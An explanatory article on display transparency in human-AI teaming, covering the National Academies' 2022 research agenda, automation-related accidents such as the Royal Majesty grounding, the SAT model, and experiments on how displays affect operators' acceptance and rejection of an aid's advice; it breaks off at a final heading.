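# Showing human operators what an AI teammate is doing, why, and what it will do next

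## What the National Academies' report asks for

Display transparency means giving operators real-time information that lets them understand what an AI system is doing and predict what it will do next. Operators are the people who supervise the system or work alongside it during a task. The subject belongs to human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, and predates modern AI. Pilots, ships' officers and plant controllers have worked with automation for decades, and accident investigators have described many cases in which the automation changed what it was doing and nobody noticed. In 2022 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the country on science and technology, published a research agenda on teams of people and AI systems. Part of it concerns display transparency.

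### A ship that was 17 miles off course

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran aground on a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket Island, some 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody died, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. About an hour after the ship left port, its GPS antenna cable had come loose, and the receiver had switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and compass heading without accounting for wind or current. The autopilot kept steering by these estimates as if they were satellite positions. For more than 34 hours, wind and sea pushed the ship west of its track.

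According to *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) to the receiver's manufacturer, the receiver did signal the change, with a one-second beep and the letters DR and SOL, "very small", on its screen. The unit was in the chart room, behind the console where the officers kept watch. A loud external alarm was available, but the installer had not connected it. The receiver also flagged its position data as invalid, but the autopilot's maker had not programmed the autopilot to check the flag. The NTSB listed the officers' overreliance on automation first in its statement of probable cause. It also blamed their training, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on several cues that the ship was off course.

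The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats the operator's side of such problems as a matter of situation awareness. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist, defined the term in 1988 as perceiving the elements of a situation (level 1), comprehending what they mean (level 2) and projecting how they will develop in the near future (level 3). On the Royal Majesty, level 1 would have meant seeing the letters DR, level 2 realizing that every position on the chart was now an estimate, and level 3 foreseeing that an easterly wind would carry the ship toward the shoals. The officers missed the letters, so they had no basis for working out the rest. As evidence that situation awareness matters, the report cites a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where it predicted performance, though a count of supporting studies doesn't show how strong the link is.

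Situation awareness changes from minute to minute, while a mental model is an operator's lasting understanding of how a system works and where it fails, built through training and experience. The officers of the Royal Majesty trusted an alarm that sounded when the receiver's position and the autopilot's dead-reckoned position differed by more than 200 meters. Once the receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, using the same speed and compass inputs, the two positions agreed almost exactly and the alarm stayed silent. An officer with an accurate mental model would have known that this silence did not confirm the ship's position.

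The officers' job had also changed. Navigators used to work out the ship's position themselves, but these officers watched equipment that did it for them, and the hourly positions they plotted by hand came from the same faulty receiver. Researchers describe people in this role as out of the loop. The National Academies committee reviewed decades of work on this and reports that people who oversee automation are less aware of the system and its surroundings than people who do the task by hand, so they are slower to spot a problem and slower to understand it. People get bored or turn to other tasks when automation works well, and its wrong advice makes them more likely to make the same error.

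Alongside this account of operators, the committee listed weaknesses of AI, such as failing on inputs unlike its training data. It expected AI to remain inadequate in most novel situations for the foreseeable future. That forecast quickly became outdated, but the argument about operators does not depend on it. When a system seldom fails, the people watching it have even less reason to pay attention and less practice at catching failures.

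### Who commissioned the report, and for what setting

The 711th Human Performance Wing of the Air Force Research Laboratory asked for the study to help set its research agenda. Endsley, who works at the firm SA Technologies, chaired a committee of eleven, most of them university researchers. They had nine months from May 2021 and worked from the published literature and a two-day online workshop. They ran no experiments, and many of the report's central statements are qualified with "in the committee's judgment" or similar words. Much of the framework is Endsley's own, including the definition of situation awareness and, with two co-authors, the core of the definition of transparency. Outside experts reviewed the report before publication, but a designer who uses it is still adopting one influential school's way of dividing up the problem.

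The setting is multi-domain operations, the US military's term for combined action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, together with the contest over information and the electromagnetic spectrum. Command staffs have to combine data from systems that do not readily share it. Their teams may form at short notice from people who have never worked together, differ in training, vocabulary and security clearance, and come and go between shifts. The military wants AI to sift surveillance data, draft plans and speed up targeting. Under these conditions, an operator may not have had months to get to know a particular AI system.

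The National Academies told the committee to exclude human-robot interaction and the teaming of manned with unmanned aircraft, and to concentrate on human effectiveness rather than computer science. The committee nevertheless expected many of its objectives to apply well beyond the military.

### Display transparency and explainability

Chapter 4 of the published edition covers situation awareness. One of its objectives, 4-3, is to find better ways to make people aware of AI systems' status, goals, assigned tasks and projected actions, the validity of their data, and their confidence. Chapter 5 covers how to do this.

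The National Academies committee limits "transparency" to what the person overseeing a system needs in order to get a job done, leaving aside other meanings such as openness about a company's practices, training data or algorithms. It defines transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system" and adds, from work by Chen and colleagues, that the operator should be able to grasp the system's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. In this sense, a large sign on the console reading "position estimated, no satellite signal" would have done much more to make the Royal Majesty's autopilot transparent than publishing its source code.

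The committee divides transparency into two components. Display transparency gives operators a real-time understanding of the system's actions and directly supports their situation awareness. Explainability is the ability to give satisfactory, accurate and efficient explanations of results the system has already produced, including the logic and factors behind them. Explanations mainly improve the operator's mental model. The boundary is a little soft, as the committee concedes in a footnote, because a system whose designers anticipate the question can give its reasons with a recommendation or even before it, though those reasons still concern a decision already made.

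The committee's main practical conclusion from this division is that in fast-moving operations people will decide mostly from the real-time display, while explanations will help mainly by improving the mental model they bring to the next occasion. Explanations take effort to read and more effort to judge, and operators tend to want them most when their workload is high. Explanations therefore belong in quieter periods, such as planning, when a staff is weighing a proposed course of action, or the review after a mission. Where there is enough time, the committee expects both displays and explanations to influence the decision.

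The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* shows how little time a crew can have. On approach to San Francisco in July 2013, the pilot flying moved the thrust levers to idle, which put the autothrottle into a mode that does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots watching the approach noted the change. At 500 feet above the airport, the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, which at that rate left roughly 25 seconds before it reached the ground. The crew became aware of the low speed at about 200 feet and began to abort the landing below 100 feet, too late to avoid the seawall. Three passengers died. The crew could not have used an explanation of the autothrottle's logic in those seconds, but a conspicuous sign that nothing was holding the speed might have helped. The explanation belonged in training, and the NTSB listed inadequate description of these systems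 in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training among the contributing factors.

The committee labels its claim about time pressure as opinion. The claim is plausible and fits the two accidents, but no experiment in the chapter compares a real-time display with an after-the-fact explanation under rising time pressure. The committee has stronger evidence that displays help at all. It cites a review by Wickens and colleagues of 15 studies of automation transparency, which found significant support for the idea that transparency offsets the harm of being out of the loop, although the experimental record as a whole is more mixed.

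### The four objectives on displays

Research Objective 5-1, on information requirements, is "to determine the value of specific types of transparency information" for situation awareness, trust and performance. The committee collected published lists of what a system should show and found that they broadly agreed on current state, goals, plans and progress. The lists also included raw data, reasons, limits of competence, confidence, predicted outcomes and past reliability. The SAT model of Chen and colleagues sorts some of this information into levels. Experiments on "transparency" have tested quite different selections from these lists, so their results are hard to compare, and when a display does well it is hard to tell which type of information was responsible. The committee wants researchers to work out the value of each type for different tasks, contexts, amounts of available time and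 kinds of user. For designers, this is the most pressing of the four objectives, because every added item takes up space and attention.

In Objective 5-2, on display methods, the committee asks for the best ways to present each type of information "without creating overload", so as to improve performance, situation awareness and trust calibration (how closely people's trust in a system matches its reliability). The usual advice is to keep displays simple, graphical and integrated. The committee sees a lack of evidence from AI systems doing realistic military tasks, and of guidelines that a designer could follow.

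Confidence is particularly hard to convey because the uncertainty can be in the system's data, what the data mean, what will happen next, or whether a chosen action will work, and a single percentage doesn't show which. Endsley and Kiris found in 1994 that the way a system's confidence was presented changed how long people took to decide.

The same objective contains what may be the hardest request in the chapter. The committee wants displays to show when an AI system is at or near the limits of its competence, even when the system cannot detect this itself. The Royal Majesty's autopilot could not have warned that its position data was bad, however well designed its display, because it never detected the problem. Such a warning has to come from another source, such as an independent sensor or a second system. The ship carried a separate radio-navigation receiver that showed the correct position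 at the site of the grounding.

In Objective 5-3, the committee calls for research on what it terms transparency temporality, meaning whether operators should get each kind of information in real time, beforehand in training and briefings, or afterward in reviews. The objective also covers whether a display should offer information continuously, in sequence or on demand. Researchers still disagree about real-time displays. Some expect them to become more necessary with AI that learns, while others think people in combat will be too busy to evaluate an AI system at all. The committee leans toward real-time displays elsewhere in the chapter, but in the objective it leaves the answer to research on specific types of operation.

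In Objective 5-4, the committee calls for "additional transparency requirements and methodologies" for AI built on machine learning. Such a system can change its capabilities, logic and strategy after its operators have finished training, and neither its reasoning nor the effect of its training data is easy to inspect. An operator's mental model can therefore become outdated through no fault of the operator, and the display has to keep it current. The committee also includes several loosely related questions in this objective: whether it helps for the AI system to have information about the human's state and intentions, how transparency affects trust and performance when a chain of command and changing rules of engagement shape the decision, and what happens when responsibility is spread across a group. It describes this last area as largely unexplored.

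Objectives 5-5 to 5-9 are about explainability. They cover how explanations affect trust, how to adapt them to the person receiving them, how to explain what a system has learned and how it has changed, what happens when an explanation makes a machine seem human, and whether AI systems would perform better if people explained themselves to the systems.

### How the agenda fared

The full report contains 57 research objectives. The National Academies committee sorted them into near-term (one to five years), mid-term (six to ten) and far-term (eleven to fifteen), but did not fully rank them because it considered them all important. Wong, Chiou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming for the U.S. Navy* that the US Navy needed a shorter list because no organization can pursue every objective at once. The Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific, a Navy laboratory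 in San Diego, brought together 23 human factors scientists, computer scientists and active-duty sailors, who identified five priorities across the near, middle and far term. A panel presented the results at the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in Phoenix in September 2024.

In *Addressing Challenges of Human-AI Teaming Experiments using Naval AI Systems* (2025), Wong, Bennett and colleagues at the same laboratory describe plans to test two prototypes. One, PADRE-UxS, helps staff replan missions for uncrewed vehicles by identifying constraints such as rules of engagement, proposing alternative courses of action and offering explanations in context. Sailors with the right experience are scarce, so the team plans to try ideas on college students and Navy civilians, then validate the promising ones with active-duty sailors. The team also notes that the field has few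 reliable, objective measures of how well people and AI work together, which makes it hard to tell whether a display has improved teamwork.

Endsley also applied the argument to civilian regulation. In comments on the first draft of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI risk management framework, Endsley cited the report and raised display transparency as a significant issue for people overseeing AI.

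In 2025, the Air Force wing that commissioned the report took part in three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that the experiments were meant to test how far AI tools could speed up and improve air battle managers' decisions, and that the Air Force planned three more events for 2026. Canadian and British operators joined the third experiment, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. DASH shares a sponsor and subject with the 2022 agenda, but its stated aim is faster and better decisions, which a team can achieve in a trial without anyone learning which information on the screen helped.

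## Choosing what to show and when

Suppose an operator is guarding a harbor at night with two uncrewed aircraft, and radar picks up an unidentified boat near the east pier. Aircraft A is 4 kilometers from the boat and could reach it in four minutes. Aircraft B is 9 kilometers away and would take six. A decision aid recommends sending B for a closer look. If the screen shows nothing else, the operator has to guess whether there is a good reason to send B or the aid has made a mistake.

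*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) discusses a similar case, in which the closest vehicle lacks the equipment for the job. The paper's SAT model, developed at the US Army Research Laboratory, categorizes the information a display could show in such a case.

### The three levels of the SAT model

Level 1 covers what the agent (the aid, in this example) is doing, including its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 covers why, including its reasoning and the constraints and opportunities it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and the uncertainty in those predictions.

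The levels mirror Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe what an interface supplies rather than what a person knows. Endsley's levels build on one another, whereas Chen and colleagues think a display can sometimes skip one. They suggest that the proposed action and its predicted outcome may be enough under time pressure. In *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defense science agency, Bhaskara (2017) points out that nobody had tested this. In the harbor, the short version would read "Send B, arrives in six minutes", which leaves out the one fact that explains the odd choice.

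The model's other main source is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) framework for building software agents (Rao and Georgeff, 1995). Beliefs are the agent's information about the world, desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it has committed to pursuing. The harbor aid might hold the belief that A has no night camera, the desire to identify the boat, and the intention to fly B to the pier. *Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) places desires and intentions at level 1 and beliefs at level 2. BDI software keeps the three as separate records, so a display can read them directly, but other kinds of AI may not keep such records. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Archibald, Calder and colleagues, 2021) extends one BDI programming language to make the internal state of each task available.

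A full screen for the harbor aid might contain the following.

| SAT level | On the screen | Error the operator could catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal: identify the boat at the east pier | The commander has since asked about a different boat |
| 1 | Proposed action: send B along the shore | The route crosses airspace that closed an hour ago |
| 1 | Status: A and B ready, B has 40% fuel | Mechanics have grounded B |
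| 2 | Reason: A has no night camera | Technicians fitted one this afternoon |
| 2 | Priorities: a clear picture matters more than a fast arrival | The commander wants the fastest possible look |
| 3 | Expected result: arrival in 6 minutes, 22% fuel on return | B's next task needs 30% |
| 3 | Uncertainty: arrival could take up to 9 minutes | The boat will probably leave within 8 |
| 3 | Limit: the wind report is 50 minutes old | The wind has changed, so the time and fuel estimates are wrong |

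Nearly every row depends on the operator knowing something the aid does not. The stated reason for rejecting A helps an operator who has heard about the new camera but only reassures one who hasn't. A designer can test each item by asking who on the shift could notice that it was wrong.

Much of this can be graphical. Kilgore and Voshell, cited by Chen and colleagues, propose drawing a vehicle's icon larger the sooner it can arrive and more solid the better it suits the task. Aircraft A would then appear large but faint and B smaller but solid, so the operator could see the trade-off without reading anything. Kilgore and Voshell also suggest showing fuel as a row of blocks with a red line at the refueling limit. The blocks a new plan would use turn red if they fall below the line.

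The levels overlap more than the table suggests. Chen and colleagues, for example, list the agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Two displays described as "level 2" may therefore have little in common, so a designer should check which items an experiment put on the screen.

### What other lists add

In 2013 Lyons proposed a broader list for robots, which Bhaskara summarizes. Lyons wanted operators to understand a robot's purpose, its current task and progress, how it analyzes information, and how it senses its surroundings. The first three overlap heavily with the SAT model. The last gives more weight to the environment, including hostile conditions and time limits that could affect how well the robot works. Lyons's example of analysis is a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over if someone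 has tampered with the sensors.

Lyons also said the robot should show which tasks it and the operator are each responsible for, and what it has detected about the operator's condition, such as fatigue. In the harbor, the aid might pick the aircraft while the operator warns the patrol boat. If the screen doesn't show this division, the operator might expect the aid to warn the boat, and neither would do it.

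Table 5-1, the National Academies committee's compilation of published lists, adds an item from Endsley and Wickens: the raw data behind a system's assessment. For the harbor aid, this could be the radar returns it has grouped as one boat. An operator who saw two separate returns would have grounds to doubt everything the aid concluded from that grouping, and no statement of the aid's reasons would have revealed the problem. The compilation also covers the system's limits and history. If B's last three night flights had produced unusable pictures, that would be worth showing on the screen.

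The SAT model has since moved closer to Lyons's approach. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) adds teamwork and two-way communication to the model, so the person and the agent each share their goals, reasoning and projections, as well as what they are contributing to the joint task. The revision also links the three levels in loops. A new plan changes the reasoning and the predicted outcome, and when a prediction fails, the agent returns to planning.

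A two-way display lets the operator correct an error as well as see it. If the screen shows that the harbor aid is ranking picture quality above speed, the operator can tell it to reverse the two and get a new recommendation. With a one-way display, the operator would have to override the aid for that boat and again for the next. Two-way displays do add work, since someone has to enter the correction. The experiments behind the revision all tested information flowing from agent to human, so communication in the other direction was still a proposal in 2018.

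### Four kinds of uncertainty

The uncertainty row in the harbor table covers only arrival time. The National Academies committee takes its four kinds of uncertainty from Endsley and Jones, and each could affect the recommendation to send B:

- Data uncertainty concerns the inputs, which may be missing, old, noisy or contradictory. The boat's position might come from a single radar return three minutes ago.
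- Comprehension uncertainty concerns what the data mean. The aid may have classified the boat as a fishing vessel when it could equally be a smuggler's.
- Projection uncertainty concerns what will happen next. A headwind could stretch B's flight from six minutes to nine.
- Decision uncertainty concerns whether the chosen action will achieve its purpose. B could arrive on time and still fail to get a readable picture of the hull.

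The operator would respond to each one differently, by requesting another radar sweep, asking the harbor office about expected traffic, launching B at once, or sending both aircraft.

There is less agreement on how to show uncertainty. Chen and colleagues call the literature "anything but clear" but offer some principles. They prefer ranges to numerical probabilities, and graphics to numbers when people need to compare options. They also want operators trained to interpret extreme values, because people misjudge probabilities close to zero or one. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. They cite an air traffic study by Bass and colleagues in which colors and symbols marking the uncertainty around an aircraft's speed and heading worked better than a single probability. Adding the projected flight path did not significantly improve accuracy.

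Their remaining principle is that displays in military settings should state the chance of mission success rather than failure, because people take bigger gambles when a choice is framed as a loss. This advice needs some care, because if the wording changes the decision while the facts stay the same, the designer is influencing the operator with either wording.

### Adding one level at a time

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model on a task much like the harbor one. An agent proposed two plans for using a group of uncrewed vehicles and marked one as its top recommendation, and participants chose between them. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the top recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence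 report or the commander's intent.

The basic display showed only the plan. The second also gave the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display was supposed to add level 3, but Bhaskara describes the addition as information about uncertainty, such as a note that the effect of fog on speed was unknown.

The National Academies committee reports that adding reasons raised correct use of the agent by 11% and correct rejection by 12%, and that adding level 3 raised them by a further 2% and 14%. Bhaskara's figures for the two fuller displays show that these are percentage points. Adding level 3 raised correct rejection from 67% to 81%, which is 14 points but a relative increase of about 21%. Bhaskara gives no rates for the basic display, so the first row below is calculated by subtraction.

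| Display | Correct recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | about 76% | about 55% |
| Levels 1 and 2 | 87% | 67% |
| Levels 1, 2 and 3 | 89% | 81% |

Someone who accepted every recommendation would have got five of every eight missions right. At the rates in the table, participants averaged about 5.5 with the basic display, 6.4 with reasons and 6.9 with all three levels. The basic display was barely better than accepting everything, and adding reasons made the largest difference. Adding uncertainty information hardly changed how often people accepted correct recommendations but helped them reject wrong ones, which is what a safety-minded designer would most want. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time.

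The experiment has some limitations. Chan objects that participants had to pick one of the two plans and could not change them or reject both, so choosing a plan did not mean agreeing with it. The supporting information was also always accurate, even when the recommendation was wrong, which is not guaranteed in real systems. Because each display contained everything in the one before, no participant saw the uncertainty information without also seeing the reasons.

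*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) examined a similar base-defense task but separated the two parts of level 3, projections and uncertainty. The simplest display covered levels 1 and 2, the next added projections, and the fullest added uncertainty. Participants again performed best with the fullest display and did not report a higher workload, but this time they took longer to decide. They trusted the agent's decisions most, and found the interface easiest to use, when it showed projections without uncertainty. An earlier chapter on this research, *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2017), had warned that showing uncertainty could reduce trust and usability.

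A drop in trust can be appropriate. Chen and colleagues expected a transparent display to lower trust in an unreliable agent. A harbor operator who trusts the aid a little less after learning that its wind report is 50 minutes old has understood the display. Lower usability is harder to justify because people may stop reading a screen they find awkward.

The Autonomous Squad Member experiments measured awareness more directly, using a simulated ground robot that traveled with an infantry squad. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 students into three groups of 15. The first group saw colored icons for the state of the robot's battery, sensors, mechanics and communications. The second also saw map zones where shelling, terrain or jamming could hurt the robot or conditions could help it. The third saw all of this plus projected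 resources and uncertainty. During six scenarios, the experimenters repeatedly asked participants questions such as which resource had most recently dropped.

On the four questions that every group could fairly answer and that met the statistical assumptions, average scores were 78% for the status display, 78% with the zones added and 76% with everything. A combined test found a difference among the groups (p = 0.014), but no two groups differed significantly, and the two fuller displays were practically indistinguishable (p = 0.978). With 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it doesn't support the idea that each added level makes operators more aware.

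In a later experiment on the same robot, Selkowitz and colleagues had every participant use four displays, which makes smaller differences easier to detect. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better when the display showed projections as well as reasons. The effects were modest, and showing uncertainty too brought no further improvement. Participants' basic awareness of the robot's status was the same with all four displays.

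Some added information made people perform worse. In a route-planning study that Bhaskara reviews, people used more fuel when the display gave reasons and predictions than when it gave only reasons. In another study, an aid recommended changes to a convoy's route. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the aid stated its reason, such as dense fog ahead, but adding the age of the fog report removed that benefit. Participants may not have known how to interpret "1 hour". The last row of the harbor screen has the same weakness, and "old wind report, B may arrive late" would be better than the report's age alone.

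Together, the experiments support showing reasons first. Uncertainty comes next where wrong recommendations have serious consequences, provided the designer tests the wording. Projections have weaker support because they improved awareness in one experiment but worsened route choices in another.

### Real time, beforehand or afterward

In all these experiments, the information appeared on the screen during the task. Endsley expects such real-time information to matter more with AI that learns. Suppose the harbor aid has learned from recent flights that B takes better pictures in rain and has begun to choose it on wet nights. An operator who trained in the spring could not have expected that. Miller argued in 2021 that busy operators should instead learn about the system in training, planning and briefings, or review its behavior in debriefings.

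The disagreement is mainly about whether to show reasons, limits and confidence live or cover them in a briefing, since they change during a shift and take effort to judge. There is little dispute that B's arrival time tonight has to be shown live, or that a briefing is enough to tell operators that the aid always favors aircraft with enough fuel to return.

The evidence on workload is mixed. Helldin, in a target-classification study that Chan describes, found that showing an aid's reasoning improved performance but increased decision time and workload, which fits Miller's worry. The screen with reasoning also contained far more information than the others, however, so the amount of information could have caused these increases. Rovira and colleagues used green, yellow and red to show how reliable each of an aid's information sources was. This improved performance only when task demands were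 high, which Miller's argument would not predict. But reading a color is much faster than weighing a paragraph, so busy operators may well be able to use real-time information if the designer has already reduced it to something they can see at a glance. None of these studies put people under strain comparable to combat.

A designer who chooses to show information in real time still has to decide whether it stays on the screen, appears in a fixed order or appears only on request. Continuous display makes changes visible but adds clutter. A fixed sequence takes the operator through the reasoning step by step, but spends time on points that may already be clear. On-demand display keeps the screen uncluttered, but Chen and colleagues warn that when a menu closes after use, people have to remember what was in it.

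In *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents*, Vered, Howe and colleagues (2020) compared presenting information in a fixed sequence with providing it on request, using a simulation with several vehicles. On-demand access increased trust, and performance was as good or sometimes better. The result favors letting operators choose what to look at, but it does not cover cases where they don't realize there is anything to ask about. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, could have looked at the receiver at any time during those 34 hours. In such cases the system itself has to attract attention, the other capability Archibald and colleagues built into their agents.

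For the harbor aid, a reasonable first design would keep the recommendation, a one-line reason and the range of arrival times on the screen. Operators could press a button to see the priorities and radar returns, and an alert could appear whenever the aid changed its recommendation or lost a data source. Operators would learn about the aid's general strengths and past record in training, with updates at the start of each shift.

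## Testing whether the display helps

Once the harbor display is ready, its designer needs to find out whether operators accept the aid's good recommendations and reject its bad ones, what they understand while doing so, and how much effort it takes. Asking operators if they like the display is the easiest test, but one of the least informative.

### Awareness and workload

The Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, tests an operator's awareness during a simulated task. The simulation freezes without warning, the screen goes blank, and the operator answers questions about the situation. The experimenter scores the answers against the simulator's records. In the harbor scenario, the experimenter might ask how much fuel aircraft B has (level 1), why the aid passed over aircraft A (level 2), and when B will reach the boat (level 3).

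A simpler method, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks people to rate their own awareness. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, suggest that SART may really measure how confident people are in their awareness. In one experiment they reviewed, SAGAT detected a benefit that SART did not.

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each on a 100-point scale, and the experimenter averages the six ratings. The questionnaire takes too long to fill in during a task, so researchers often also ask for a single quick rating every minute or so, or record pupil size and heart rate.

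### Hits, rejections and bias

When an aid's advice is either right or wrong and the operator either accepts or rejects it, the experimenter can count four outcomes. The hit rate, H, is the share of correct recommendations that the operator accepts. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects.

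Neither rate means much alone. An operator who accepts everything has a perfect hit rate and catches no errors. Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), and a measure of bias, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the operator cannot tell good advice from bad. A negative c means the operator leans toward agreeing with the aid. With a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 28%, z(H) is 1.04 and z(F) is −0.58, so d′ is 1.62 and c is −0.23. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would give infinite values, so researchers adjust them slightly inward before calculating.

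A higher d′ does not necessarily mean the operator catches more errors. If the hit rate rises to 91% and the false alarm rate stays at 28%, d′ rises to 1.92 even though the operator accepts just as much bad advice. Anyone judging a display should therefore ask for both rates as well as d′.

### Why trust ratings prove little

In many experiments, people also rate how much they trust the aid. A higher rating is good only if the aid is reliable enough to justify it, and an average rating can't show whether people trust the aid less when it is wrong.

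Ratings are also a weak guide to behavior. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had students steer a simulated ship with a collision-avoidance aid. The correlation between a person's trust rating and how often that person followed the aid's advice ranged from 0.45 to 0.67, so trust accounted for between 20% and 45% of the variation. They also cite a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens that found no significant correlation between the two across studies. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), an explanation raised average trust from 5.03 to 5.49 on a seven-point scale but made no difference to how often participants accepted the aid's wrong recommendations, which was 71% of the time.

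### More hits, but no more errors caught

An experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) shows why the two rates need separate attention. In each of 200 missions, 131 undergraduates had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could spot the vehicle, how much weight the mission gave each of these, and conditions such as rain along the route. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

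For half the missions, students saw a basic display with the weight the aid gave each factor. For the other half, they also saw bar graphs of its calculations, including which conditions it had counted and how much each affected the result. When the aid was wrong, it had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect, and the graphs showed the mistake. For example, the map might show rain on the route, but the graph would have no symbol for it. About half the students also saw each recommendation labeled either "highly confident" or "somewhat confident".

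The table converts Tatasciore and colleagues' average rates into decisions per 100 missions, of which 75 came with correct advice and 25 with wrong advice. (One summary table in the paper has the hit rates for the two displays swapped. These figures come from the more detailed table, which agrees with the text.)

| Per 100 missions | Basic display | Full display | Basic display with labels | Full display with labels |
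|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 63.8 | 68.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Correct advice not accepted | 11.3 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 6.8 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 18.0 | 18.3 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Wrong advice not rejected | 7.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| All right decisions | 81.8 | 86.5 | 83.3 | 86.5 |

Without labels, the full display added almost five right decisions per 100, nearly all because students accepted correct recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. They also made correct decisions about a second faster, at 10.7 seconds instead of 11.9, and rated their workload slightly lower. But the graphs did almost nothing for a designer whose main worry is bad advice. Students accepted about seven wrong recommendations with either display, and c moved from −0.23 to −0.40, which means they leaned more toward agreeing with the aid.

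The two groups of students had also scored 84% and 82% in practice missions without the aid. With the basic display they did about as well as they had alone, despite more practice, so the aid helped only when they could see its calculations.

Other experiments with similar tasks show the same imbalance. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), found that a fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 94% but left correct rejections unchanged. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people given more transparency rejected fewer wrong recommendations and became less able to tell good advice from bad. This is probably because a tidy set of calculations looks convincing at a glance, and finding the flaw means checking them against the map. Mercado's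 participants rejected more bad advice with a fuller display, but in that experiment the advice was wrong because the aid had not considered outside information.

Laboratory results may overstate how well a display exposes errors. Experimenters need many wrong recommendations to measure how often people reject them, so they use aids that fail far more often than most organizations would accept. Gegoff and colleagues compared two levels of reliability and found that people with the fuller display rejected a smaller share of the wrong advice when the aid was more reliable.

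### Confidence labels

The confidence labels in the vehicle experiment were accurate. "Highly confident" advice was right in 45 of 50 missions and "somewhat confident" advice in 30 of 50, and the students knew the labels meant 90% and 60%. The students also paid attention to the labels. With the full display, they accepted 93% of correct advice marked highly confident and 89% of correct advice marked somewhat confident. But they rejected only 67% of wrong advice marked highly confident, compared with 75% of wrong advice marked somewhat confident. These gains and losses canceled out, and the labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust.

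The labels did not prompt students to make better use of the graphs either. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected a low-confidence label to prompt people to check the calculations when this was most worthwhile. But the full display improved decisions by about as much with labels as without them, so if the labels did prompt this checking, it didn't help.

A 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter had a more encouraging result. Some pilots saw a continuously updated graph of an aid's confidence in its advice about ice on the aircraft, while others knew only the aid's overall reliability. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the pilots with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice. However, low-confidence advice in that experiment was right only 25% of the time, so doing the opposite was usually correct, and some pilots adopted that rule. That rule fails when advice labelled low-confidence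 is right 60% of the time, and the operator still has to work out whether a given recommendation is wrong.

Pharmer and colleagues tested numerical ratings on 56 students and found no benefit for safety, trust or compliance. The ratings ranged only from 65% to 80%, while the aid's accuracy ranged from 59% on difficult problems to 100% on easy ones, so the ratings understated how much its accuracy varied. Students who saw the ratings accepted 61% of wrong recommendations, compared with 51% among those who didn't. The difference was not significant, but each student saw only eight wrong recommendations, which is too few to rule out a harmful effect.

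An explanation given before the task did better. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told students in advance that the aid took the rules for passing other ships into account. Students then accepted 61% of its correct advice to turn left, which went against those rules, compared with 48% in an earlier study without this explanation. They also followed less of the aid's wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%. Because these were separate studies, differences in the participants or the aid could explain part of the change. Still, the result fits the National Academies committee's view that some information belongs in training.

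### A panel for Army aviators

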